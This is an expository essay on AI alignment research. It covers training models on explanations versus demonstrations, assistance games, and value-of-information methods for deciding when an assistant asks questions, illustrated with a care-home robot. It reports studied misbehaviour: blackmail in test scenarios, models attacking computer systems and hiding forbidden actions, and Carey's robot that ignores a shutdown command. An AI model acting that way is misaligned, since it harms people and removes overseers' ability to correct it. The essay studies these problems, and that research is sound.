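Next, the researchers changed how they produced the examples by telling the assistant, as it wrote its responses, to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and challenge unjust rules openly, but to leave the final decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the new model learned only from the responses. The assistant still resisted the temptation in these responses, but it discussed its values and obligations more often. Training on these conversations cut the rate to about 3%. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they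 repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 conversations in each set.

Both of these training sets resembled the tests, so a model could do well without learning anything general. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set that looked quite different from the tests. In it, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice, and Claude itself faces no temptation.

| Training set | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
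|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, actions with deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like cases, actions with deliberation, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on people's dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice improved test scores as much as training on a set of test-like cases 28 times the size. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on the advice also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour among the models the researchers compared. Training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour on the audit.

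In one of these conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to relax a rule that staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule dates from 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the approval delay. Claude declines to name a new threshold. It says it would first want to know why the 2019 response went wrong and whether anyone has fixed the cause, because if not, a higher threshold would only allow a bigger failure. It then suggests ways to speed up approval while keeping human control. Training on this conversation gives a model an example of looking for the reason behind a rule before changing it, which is much closer to what the care-home robot needs than an example of obedience.

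The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted a response for each conversation, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training, so discussing ethics was not enough on its own. But the rewriting could change what Claude advised as well as how it explained the advice, and the extra instructions in the earlier experiment also added values as well as deliberation. These comparisons show that examples with good explanations work much better than examples of good actions alone, but they don't isolate the effect of giving a reason.

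### Other explanations for the gains

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% with a large collection that emphasized the stories, although the stories were not about blackmail. Stories can explain why a character acts as it does, so this could be further evidence that learning reasons improves behaviour in new cases.

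The improvement could also have a simpler cause. The researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Stories about kind AIs may therefore improve behaviour by changing how the model predicts an AI will act, whether or not they give reasons. The researchers say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might be enough.

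*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) casts doubt on how far the effects of such documents extend. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, which also explained why each AI had avoided the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose badly, and then trained both copies in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The copy trained on good examples did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. The two scored about the same on most of the realistic conversation tests, and the average difference across tests that involved acting as an agent was not significant. On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better.

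OpenAI's researchers deliberately left out safety training, so this result fits Li, Wichers and colleagues' finding that documents achieve little without demonstrations. It is harder to reconcile with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that documents followed by fairly general chat training reduced blackmail. The documents' content may matter. OpenAI's documents explained single choices in invented scenarios, while Anthropic's set out the principles in a constitution and discussed them from many angles. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds on one model, so this is a guess.

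A model can also improve broadly without training on documents that give reasons. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used no such documents, but rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. It improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks compared with a model that had the same amount of training without those conversations. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also improved the model's conduct on other subjects. One of the traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking, so explanations played some part in the training, but the result makes it hard to argue that a model must learn the reasons before good conduct can spread.

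### When a reason does not change conduct

A model can also learn a principle without acting on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits and on conversations that displayed them. Their paper, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that the conversations helped on all of their alignment tests and the documents on most. But the researchers spent many weeks getting the documents to work at all. Their early models could name the traits when asked about good principles for an AI, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. A robot might similarly repeat the carer's reason for keeping the garden gate shut and still leave it open. The description of the traits that eventually worked best also explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them. The researchers suspect that this helped,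 though they didn't test it separately.

Training a model on reasons can even make it perform worse. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks such as deciding what stance a text takes, using either answers alone or answers with explanations. The smallest model averaged 73.4 across five tasks when trained on answers alone, but 68.1 when an explanation followed each answer. The researchers attribute such drops to the length of the explanations, which can outweigh a one-word answer in the calculation that adjusts the model. When they scored answers and explanations separately, the average rose to 77.0.

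However, explanations brought large gains on kinds of task that were missing from the training data, and the models rivalled others ten times their size. These explanations concern sentences, not norms, so the comparison with the care home is loose, but the pattern is what we would expect from the corridor. A reason can be valuable to someone facing a new kind of case, but it adds little, and may distract them, when they already know the answer to a familiar one.

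The effect may also wear off. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to give a model certain values, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. The benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training was itself aimed at preventing harm and may have reinforced what the documents taught.

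### From a developer's reasons to a carer's answer

No model asked for a reason in any of these training experiments. Developers decided which reasons the models needed and supplied them in thousands of documents or conversations. The developers were also unusually reliable sources, because they had written the rules, or at least the explanations, themselves. A carer who explains the norm about the corridor door probably didn't create it, and may have time to give only a brief reason.

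A robot would also receive its answer while working, when retraining is usually impractical. It would have to use the reason in some other way, perhaps to identify which features of a scene matter or as an explicit rule in its memory. The training experiments make it plausible that a reason can steer generalization, but the size of their effects is a poor guide to what one spoken answer would do.

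Even with training, developers can't yet be sure how a model will behave. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had behaved in notable unwanted ways, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. One reason Lindsey gives for the team's work is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

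The wording of a value is a poor guide to its effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) covers 66 values that developers commonly want their models to have. The researchers tried to predict how training a model to follow one value would change its behaviour on the others. Predictions based on written descriptions of the values were significantly worse than those based on the model's internal activity while it applied them. Two reasons may therefore look almost the same to a carer but lead a model to behave quite differently at the garden gate, or look unrelated but have much the same effect.

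## Asking as a move in a shared game

Explaining why a machine would ask for a reason requires a theory in which asking is one of the machine's possible actions and can be useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a theory, and researchers now usually call its model an assistance game.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses two faults in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning, and adopts the reward function it infers, will try to get coffee for itself. Scoring the robot on how well it serves the person easily fixes this. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were learning from them. This leaves no room for the person to explain the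 steps, or for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

### The players and the payoff

The game is M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The superscripts H and R stand for the two players, the human and the robot.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | Whether the door is open, who is nearby, whether the kitchen is running |
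| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions available to the human and to the robot | Shutting the door, waiting, asking, answering |
| T | How likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions | How likely the resident is to reach the stairs if the door is open |
| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only the human sees | Noise, the resident who wanders, habit |
| R | The reward for both players, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | Points for quiet bedrooms if θ is noise |
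| P₀ | How likely each starting state and each θ is, which gives the robot its starting belief | One third for each reason |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count | How much next month matters compared with tonight |

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ. Only the carer sees θ. At every step, the carer and the robot both see the state, choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward. They try to maximize the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the next, and so on. Nobody has to add a bonus for teaching or learning, because both can raise this total.

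Suppose the kitchen is closed for the week and the corridor is stuffy. If the staff shut the door because of noise, opening it earns 1 point. If they shut it because of the resident, opening it loses 9 points. Leaving it shut scores 0 either way. A robot that thinks the two reasons equally likely expects to lose 4 points by opening the door, so it leaves the door shut. If it asks first and the carer answers truthfully, it will open the door half the time and score 0.5 on average. It should therefore ask if the burden on the carer is worth less than half a point. A robot whose only reward was a point for every shut door would gain nothing by asking, because it would keep the door shut whatever the carer said.

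Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, see a similar problem in the usual training of chat assistants. This training rewards single replies that human raters like, which discourages the assistant from asking clarifying questions.

A machine can also ask without words. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a learner unlocks doors in a maze for someone heading to a target the learner doesn't know. By choosing which doors to unlock, the learner can see how the person responds to different mazes, and it estimates the reward much better than it could from one fixed maze.

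### Why the human teaches

The human in this game often does better by giving up a little reward to inform the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human ignores the robot, her best choice is to make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

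In the best strategy for the pair, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, and the robot expects this. At the lower limit, one of each followed by 50 of each has a total value of 51, the same as 92 staples at 1 − θ apiece.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as an expert would when working alone. The general theorem is that in some games this isn't the human's best response, even to a robot that expects it. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption, because breaking it helps them.

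### One decision-maker instead of two

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, even though each player has to consider what the other will conclude. The single decision-maker is an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the carer a list that pairs each possible reason, such as noise or the resident, with an action. The carer takes the action paired with the true reason, which gives the coordinator evidence about θ.

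The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent acting when part of the state is hidden. Each state combines a world state with a value of θ, so ten situations and three reasons make thirty states. The robot can therefore play its part perfectly using only the current world state and its current probability for each reason, without remembering every evening it has watched.

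The reduced problem is exponentially easier than the general one of two agents with private information, but POMDPs are still difficult to solve. Using a coordinator also assumes that the carer and the robot can agree on a complete strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

Their experiment used a simulation to test the claim about teaching. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game. The robot inferred which places were valuable, then started from a random square and acted alone. The researchers compared an expert human, who collected as much reward as possible, with an instructive one, who also tried to show the robot where the rewards were. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive human visited both good areas.

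Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, and its estimate of the reward function was closer to the truth. It learned best when it modelled the human as good but imperfect. It learned nothing if it modelled the human as acting randomly, and if it modelled the human as perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path. The experiment shows that teaching would help the robot learn, but since no people took part, it doesn't show that people do teach.

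### Reading an action as a lesson

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfect human with one who usually, but not always, picks the better action. Their human is pedagogic, meaning that she considers what the robot will learn from her action. Their robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her action as one she chose with this in mind. A literal robot, by contrast, interprets her as if she were acting alone. Leaving out the state and the robot's own action, two rules describe the exchange:

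probability that she does a, if θ is true ∝ exp(β × Q(a, θ))

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that she does a, if θ is true

Q(a, θ) is the total reward the pair can expect after action a, and β sets how reliably she picks the better action. Q depends on what the robot will conclude from the action, and that conclusion depends on Q, so the method is to look for values that satisfy both rules at once.

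In a simulated kitchen, a human wants soup, but the robot expects her to make salad. When she waits, a literal robot infers little from it, but a pragmatic one reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup. With four recipes and a fairly reliable human, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic human, the rates were 29% and 24%.

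Suppose the resident who wanders is out for the evening with her family. A nurse who doesn't know that the robot is learning walks past the shut door, since leaving it shut is no trouble for her. A nurse who does know may open it, make sure the robot has noticed, and shut it when the resident returns. Opening the door doesn't help the home that evening, but it teaches the robot why the door matters.

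A pragmatic robot also learns from what she leaves out. If it thinks she is teaching and she walks past the shut door, it will conclude the resident probably isn't the reason it's shut. If she was just busy, that conclusion is wrong, and the robot may later open the door while the resident is wandering.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this is the worse of the two possible misunderstandings. Their ranking of the four pairings, from best to worst, holds for every game in which both players receive the same payoff, although neighbours in it can tie:

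1. Pragmatic robot, teaching human
2. Literal robot, teaching human
3. Literal robot, human who isn't teaching
4. Pragmatic robot, human who isn't teaching

The proof has three steps. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching human, so the top pairing is at least as good as the second. Someone who teaches a literal robot does so because it helps, or at least doesn't hurt, so the second pairing is at least as good as the third. Finally, a literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, so the third pairing is at least as good as the last.

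They also used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. People who knew that a learner would see their route were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, so people do teach. Even with these people, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one, partly because people vary. The model of someone who isn't teaching better described 30% of those asked to teach. A model that predicts people's actions more accurately won't necessarily fix this, because it can still be worse at inferring what they want.

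Asking reduces the risk of this misunderstanding. A carer who has just heard "Why do you shut this door?" knows that the robot is learning, so the robot can more safely assume that she means her next words to inform it.

### Assistants that learned to seek information

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, showed that questions can arise without anybody programming them. They trained two agents together to collect objects on a small grid, and told only one of them, the principal, which kind to collect. In one version, each agent could see only the squares next to it, the principal lost points for moving, and the assistant knew the target half the time. The assistant learned to step into the principal's view when it didn't know the target. The principal went to look at the object, and took one more step towards it only if they should collect it.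 In effect, the assistant asked whether to collect the object, and the principal answered yes or no.

In a version with a larger field of view, ten people played the principal. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. But in 12% of games, the assistant collected only the wrong kind of object. It had learned to interpret the habits of its training partner, and people moved differently.

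These games had very few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns separately to predict the plan and the person's next action, and uses both predictions to search through possible future actions.

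The assistant also needed a model of the person it was helping. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real players poorly. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with recordings of five people at work. With one such model as its partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert and 4.0 for a human expert. If the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed others at the same height.

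This assistant couldn't talk, so the study offers little evidence about verbal questions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as actions in the same kind of game, so that a language model would have a reason to ask. Others have begun to do this. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses a simulated user to train an assistant to choose between answering and asking, depending on the penalty for asking.

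In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (July 2026) study games in which a human and an assistant play many rounds and learn separately. They give the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee: over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too and the assistant to see the reward after every round, and carers won't follow an algorithm or report a reward each round.

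*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which one action can settle what the human's goal is. In one example, two blocks are already in place, and the human and the robot will each add one. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants the first shape and places her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that she was certain to do this if she wanted the first shape and had an even chance of doing it if she wanted the second, so it doubles the odds of the first. But if it initially gave the first shape a probability of 20%, it now gives it only 33%, so it puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. The human could have done nothing to prevent this.

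A pragmatic robot also considers what the human would have done if she had wanted the second shape. She would have placed her block on top, because that would have left no doubt. When she places it at the side instead, the robot is immediately certain that she wants the first shape, whatever it believed before. This reasoning takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal. In reply to Milli and Dragan, the researchers argue that pragmatic robots give people more control over the outcome, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

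The method works only if every goal has its own signal and the human can give that signal without any loss. The demonstration involved two goals and simulated players. In the corridor on an ordinary evening, shutting the door is the carer's only right action whatever the reason, so it doesn't signal her reason. She can supply the missing signal by saying "the noise" or "the stairs" while she shuts the door.

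### Certain and wrong

In an assistance game, a machine asks because it is uncertain, so it stops asking once it is confident enough. In the stuffy corridor example, if the probability that the resident is the reason falls to 0.1%, the robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it opens the door at once and 0.999 if it asks first. The gain of 0.009 points is too small to justify interrupting anyone.

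That is sensible only if the true reason is among the robot's hypotheses. Suppose the staff shut the door to hold back smoke, but the robot has considered only noise, the resident and habit. The kitchen closes for good, the resident moves out, and the staff go on shutting the door. The robot grows more confident every evening that this is a habit. Once it is almost certain, it props the door open in a heatwave without asking.

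Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that such a machine may also ignore correction. Hadfield-Menell and others had argued that a robot unsure of the human's reward has an incentive to shut down when told to, since the instruction is evidence about what she wants. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 point and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on θ. A programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and prefers it whatever θ is. No answer could change its choice, so it has no reason to ask, and it carries on when the human tells it to stop.

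Missing hypotheses are hard to avoid. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by a researcher who worked on these games, says that the set of reward functions a machine considers almost certainly leaves out people's true preferences. The same essay calls it odd that the theory assumes people know their own reward function. A carer who started last week may not know why the door stays shut, and even one who has worked there for years may be wrong about the reason. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still finding out what they like. A robot could help them, but one that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than no help at all.

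The robot's model of people can therefore fail even if its list of reasons is complete. One remedy is to learn the model from data, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. *More Than Irrational* (2025) has the assistant estimate a person's cognitive limits while helping them. Neither approach guarantees that the robot will interpret a hurried answer correctly.

### Leaving room for "none of these"

One way to handle missing hypotheses is to add a catch-all. Suppose the robot gives noise and the resident 45% each as reasons for the norm, and reserves 10% for "none of these". The carer then says that an inspector insisted on the norm after a fire. If that answer has a 1% chance under each listed reason and a 20% chance under the catch-all, Bayes' rule raises "none of these" to 69%. Without the catch-all, her answer would leave noise and the resident at 50% each.

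Ordinary evidence can nearly eliminate the catch-all, "none of these". If each listed reason predicts a shut door with 95% probability and the catch-all, being vague, predicts it with 50%, then ten evenings with the door shut reduce the catch-all's probability from 10% to about 0.02%. By the time the carer mentions the fire, the robot will give almost no weight to the possibility that its list is incomplete. A designer could prevent this by having the catch-all predict a shut door with the same 95% probability, or by setting a minimum probability for the catch-all itself.

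It also needs an action, since the robot can't work out what to do from an unknown reason. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act when it sees actions that are unlikely under all of its hypotheses. At the door, the equivalent would be to keep copying the staff and ask again.

A language model could then turn the carer's words into a new hypothesis. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to list what a user might mean and to revise that list during the conversation. The list can grow instead of staying fixed, but the model can still omit smoke if nobody mentions it.

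Carey would rather not depend on the list. He argues that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on something much easier to get right, such as one small module that engineers have verified. In his example, a fixed rule to obey the command prevented the loss, except where the robot could avoid the place where people could give the command. In the care home, such a rule might require the robot to leave the door shut when a carer tells it to, however sure it is that she has no reason.

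## Deciding whether to ask

A robot that doesn't know why the staff shut a door can act on its best guess, take the most cautious option or ask a carer. Asking interrupts the carer, so it makes sense only if the robot expects the answer to improve its later actions enough to outweigh the interruption. Decision theorists worked out how to make this comparison in the 1960s, and researchers have recently applied their method to language models.

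### What an answer is worth

If the robot acts now, it chooses the action with the highest expected value, given how probable it thinks each reason is. If it asks first, it will hear one of several possible answers, revise its probabilities and then choose the best action. It can't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it averages over all of them, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The value of information is the improvement it expects:

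value of information = expected value of acting after the answer − value of acting now

The robot should ask if the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value lost by asking, is greater than the value of acting now.

Suppose it is the evening of the summer party, everyone in the care home is still awake, and the corridor is hot. Propping the door open would let in some air. If the staff shut it out of habit, or because of noise, which doesn't matter while nobody is trying to sleep, propping it open gains 10 points. But if they shut it because of the resident who wanders, propping it open loses 100 points, because she might reach the stairs.

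| Reason for shutting the door | Robot's probability | Prop it open | Keep it shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.5 | +10 | 0 |
| Resident who wanders | 0.3 | −100 | 0 |
| Habit | 0.2 | +10 | 0 |

Without asking, the robot's expected score from propping the door open is 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = −23, so it keeps the door shut and scores 0. If it asks and gets a true answer, it will prop the door open 70% of the time and keep it shut otherwise, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The answer therefore raises its expected score by 7 points, and the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than that.

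Asking doesn't make the resident any safer here, because the robot would have kept the door shut anyway. All 7 points come from not leaving people in a hot corridor for no reason.

An answer can't have a negative expected value, leaving aside the burden of asking, because the assistant could always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this well-known result for assistants that interpret answers correctly and choose the best of a fixed set of actions. The proof also requires that asking the question changes only what the assistant knows.

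### Uncertainty that makes no difference

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the resident moved out last month, and the robot now thinks noise and habit are equally likely to be the reason. A true answer would remove all of that uncertainty, a gain of one bit. But the robot should prop the door open on the evening of the party whichever reason is true, so the answer is worth nothing that evening.

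An answer can also be worth a lot even if it removes little uncertainty. Suppose the resident still lives there, and the robot thinks there is a 95% chance that the reason is noise and a 5% chance that it is the resident. A true answer would remove only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Without the answer, the robot would prop the door open and expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points, but with it the robot expects 9.5, so the answer is worth 5 points. It is worth that much because the robot's small doubt is about the one reason that would change what it does.

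Bad news may not change which decision is best. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sweet factory whose records contain out-of-date prices. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable recipe stays the same, so a planner loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the recipe. The four language models tested were only slightly better at uncovering facts that changed the best decision, as the maltose price did, than similar-sounding facts that did not.

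Whether an answer changes a decision also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. The robot should do the same thing at the party whether the reason for the norm is noise or habit, but the reason affects what it should do on a night when people are asleep and the kitchen is busy.

### Permission tonight or a reason for later

At the party, the robot could ask "May I prop this door open now?" or "Why do you shut this door in the evening?" Suppose we subtract 2 points for the burden of answering the permission question and 6 for the reason question, which takes more thought. Either answer would lead to the right decision that evening, so each is worth 7 points. The net gain is 5 points for asking permission and 1 for asking the reason.

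But there will be other hot evenings. If there are n of them with the same expected stakes, asking permission every time gives 5n points, while asking for the reason once gives 7n − 6.

| Evenings | Permission each time | Reason once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 64 |

Asking for the reason once and asking permission every evening are equal at three evenings, because one reason question loses as many points as three permission questions. From the fourth evening on, asking for the reason is better. A robot that considered only the current evening would ask permission all ten times and end up 14 points worse off.

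This calculation assumes that a "yes" settles only one evening. The carer may say yes because a colleague is sitting by the stairs, or because the resident is out with her family, and the robot can't count on either next time. If a "yes" could only mean that the resident wasn't the reason for the norm, one permission question would settle every later evening, and the robot would need to give up only 2 points instead of 6.

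It also assumes that the robot applies the reason correctly. If the robot loses an average of 1 point an evening through mistakes, asking for the reason gives 6n − 6 and overtakes permission only after six evenings. If it loses 2 points or more, permission is always better.

The robot won't know how many such evenings there will be, but it can use the expected number. If each hot evening has a probability p of being followed by another, the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − p), which reaches three when p is two thirds. A robot on loan for a weekend should probably ask permission, while one that will work in the home for years should ask for the reason.

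*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off in web agents, programs that repeatedly book travel or shop for the same person. In one example, asking which seat a traveller prefers carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. The question isn't worthwhile for one booking, but it is for four, which gain 0.20 in total. In general, asking is worthwhile if the expected number of uses exceeds the penalty for the question divided by the gain per use. At the door, knowing the reason avoids a 2-point penalty for asking permission each evening, so the threshold is again 6 ÷ 2 = 3.

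They tested this on simulated users with hidden preferences. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused. A system that counted only a question's value to the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that also counted its value to future tasks learned 80.3%.

Wang and colleagues also built a reference system that knew the users' answers and all their future tasks. It asked about only 44.9% of these preferences, so the 80.3% probably includes questions that weren't worth asking. Among users who had such preferences, counting future tasks raised the net score by a modest 0.263 points over 20 tasks, each worth at most 1 point.

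The reference system also never asked about any of these preferences until a task called for it. The care-home robot could likewise wait to ask until the first evening when the reason matters, as long as it then takes later evenings into account. But a seat preference is easier to reuse than a reason, because an agent that knows someone likes the aisle can book an aisle seat.

### Letting a language model do the sums

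The door example gave the reasons, probabilities and points, but a real assistant has to estimate them. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, proposes questions with a few possible answers, and predicts how the user would answer in each case. It then estimates how its probabilities would change after each answer. The system asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the burden of asking, and acts once no question is worth asking.

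The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model reaches a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues compare two guessing games to show that this rule ignores how much a correct answer is worth. The model earns 1 point for correctly identifying an animal in one game and 10 for correctly diagnosing a patient in the other. In both, it loses 0.05 points for each question it asks.

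In one example of the animal game, the value of another question had fallen to 0.05 after eight questions. The model was only 55% confident, but it stopped and correctly guessed an alpaca. A model waiting for 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical game, after nine questions the model was 90% confident, wrongly, that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome. Because a correct diagnosis was worth so much, further questions were still worthwhile, so the model kept asking and correctly diagnosed constipation after 13 questions in total.

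Their experiments also included choosing flights and shopping online, and across all of them the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives had an advantage because Dong and colleagues tried several settings for them and kept the best. The table shows how the scores changed with the penalty for each question when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the guessing games.

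| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

A system that estimated the value of its questions correctly would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it shouldn't do worse than one that never asks. The loss in the last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable in the medical game than in the animal game.

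The method also needs someone to state the burden of a question in the same units as its benefit. Dong and colleagues assign a fixed penalty to each question, which they acknowledge simplifies the real burden on people. Nobody has measured how much of a burden it is for a carer to stop and explain a rule about a door.

### REVOIR, step by step

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published a more elaborate system, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), in September 2026. It treats the conversation as an assistance game and can use open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. At each turn it goes through four steps:

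1. A language model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The model drafts some questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under every hypothesis, updates the probabilities and estimates how well its next action would then satisfy the user.
3. It estimates the value of acting immediately. If the user is able to correct it afterwards, it includes the benefit and the cost of that correction.
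4. It subtracts the cost of the messages and asks only if the best question beats acting. After an answer, it starts again.

One test used a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to do tasks such as making an omelette for breakfast. The simulated users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk or for drinks before food. To estimate the value of a question, REVOIR drafts a whole cooking plan, predicts the final state of the kitchen and checks it against its estimate of the users' preferences.

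The prompts for some versions of REVOIR included other users' preferences as examples. The "familiar users" in the table are those whose preferences were in these examples or in the fine-tuned policy's training data.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
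| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than the assistant that always asked.

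The decision rule doesn't fully explain these results, however, because these versions of REVOIR also kept a separate probability for each preference. When REVOIR instead compared complete sets of preferences and had no examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36%, about the same as an ordinary prompted model. An assistant can therefore follow the right rule for asking and still do badly if it tracks what people might want poorly.

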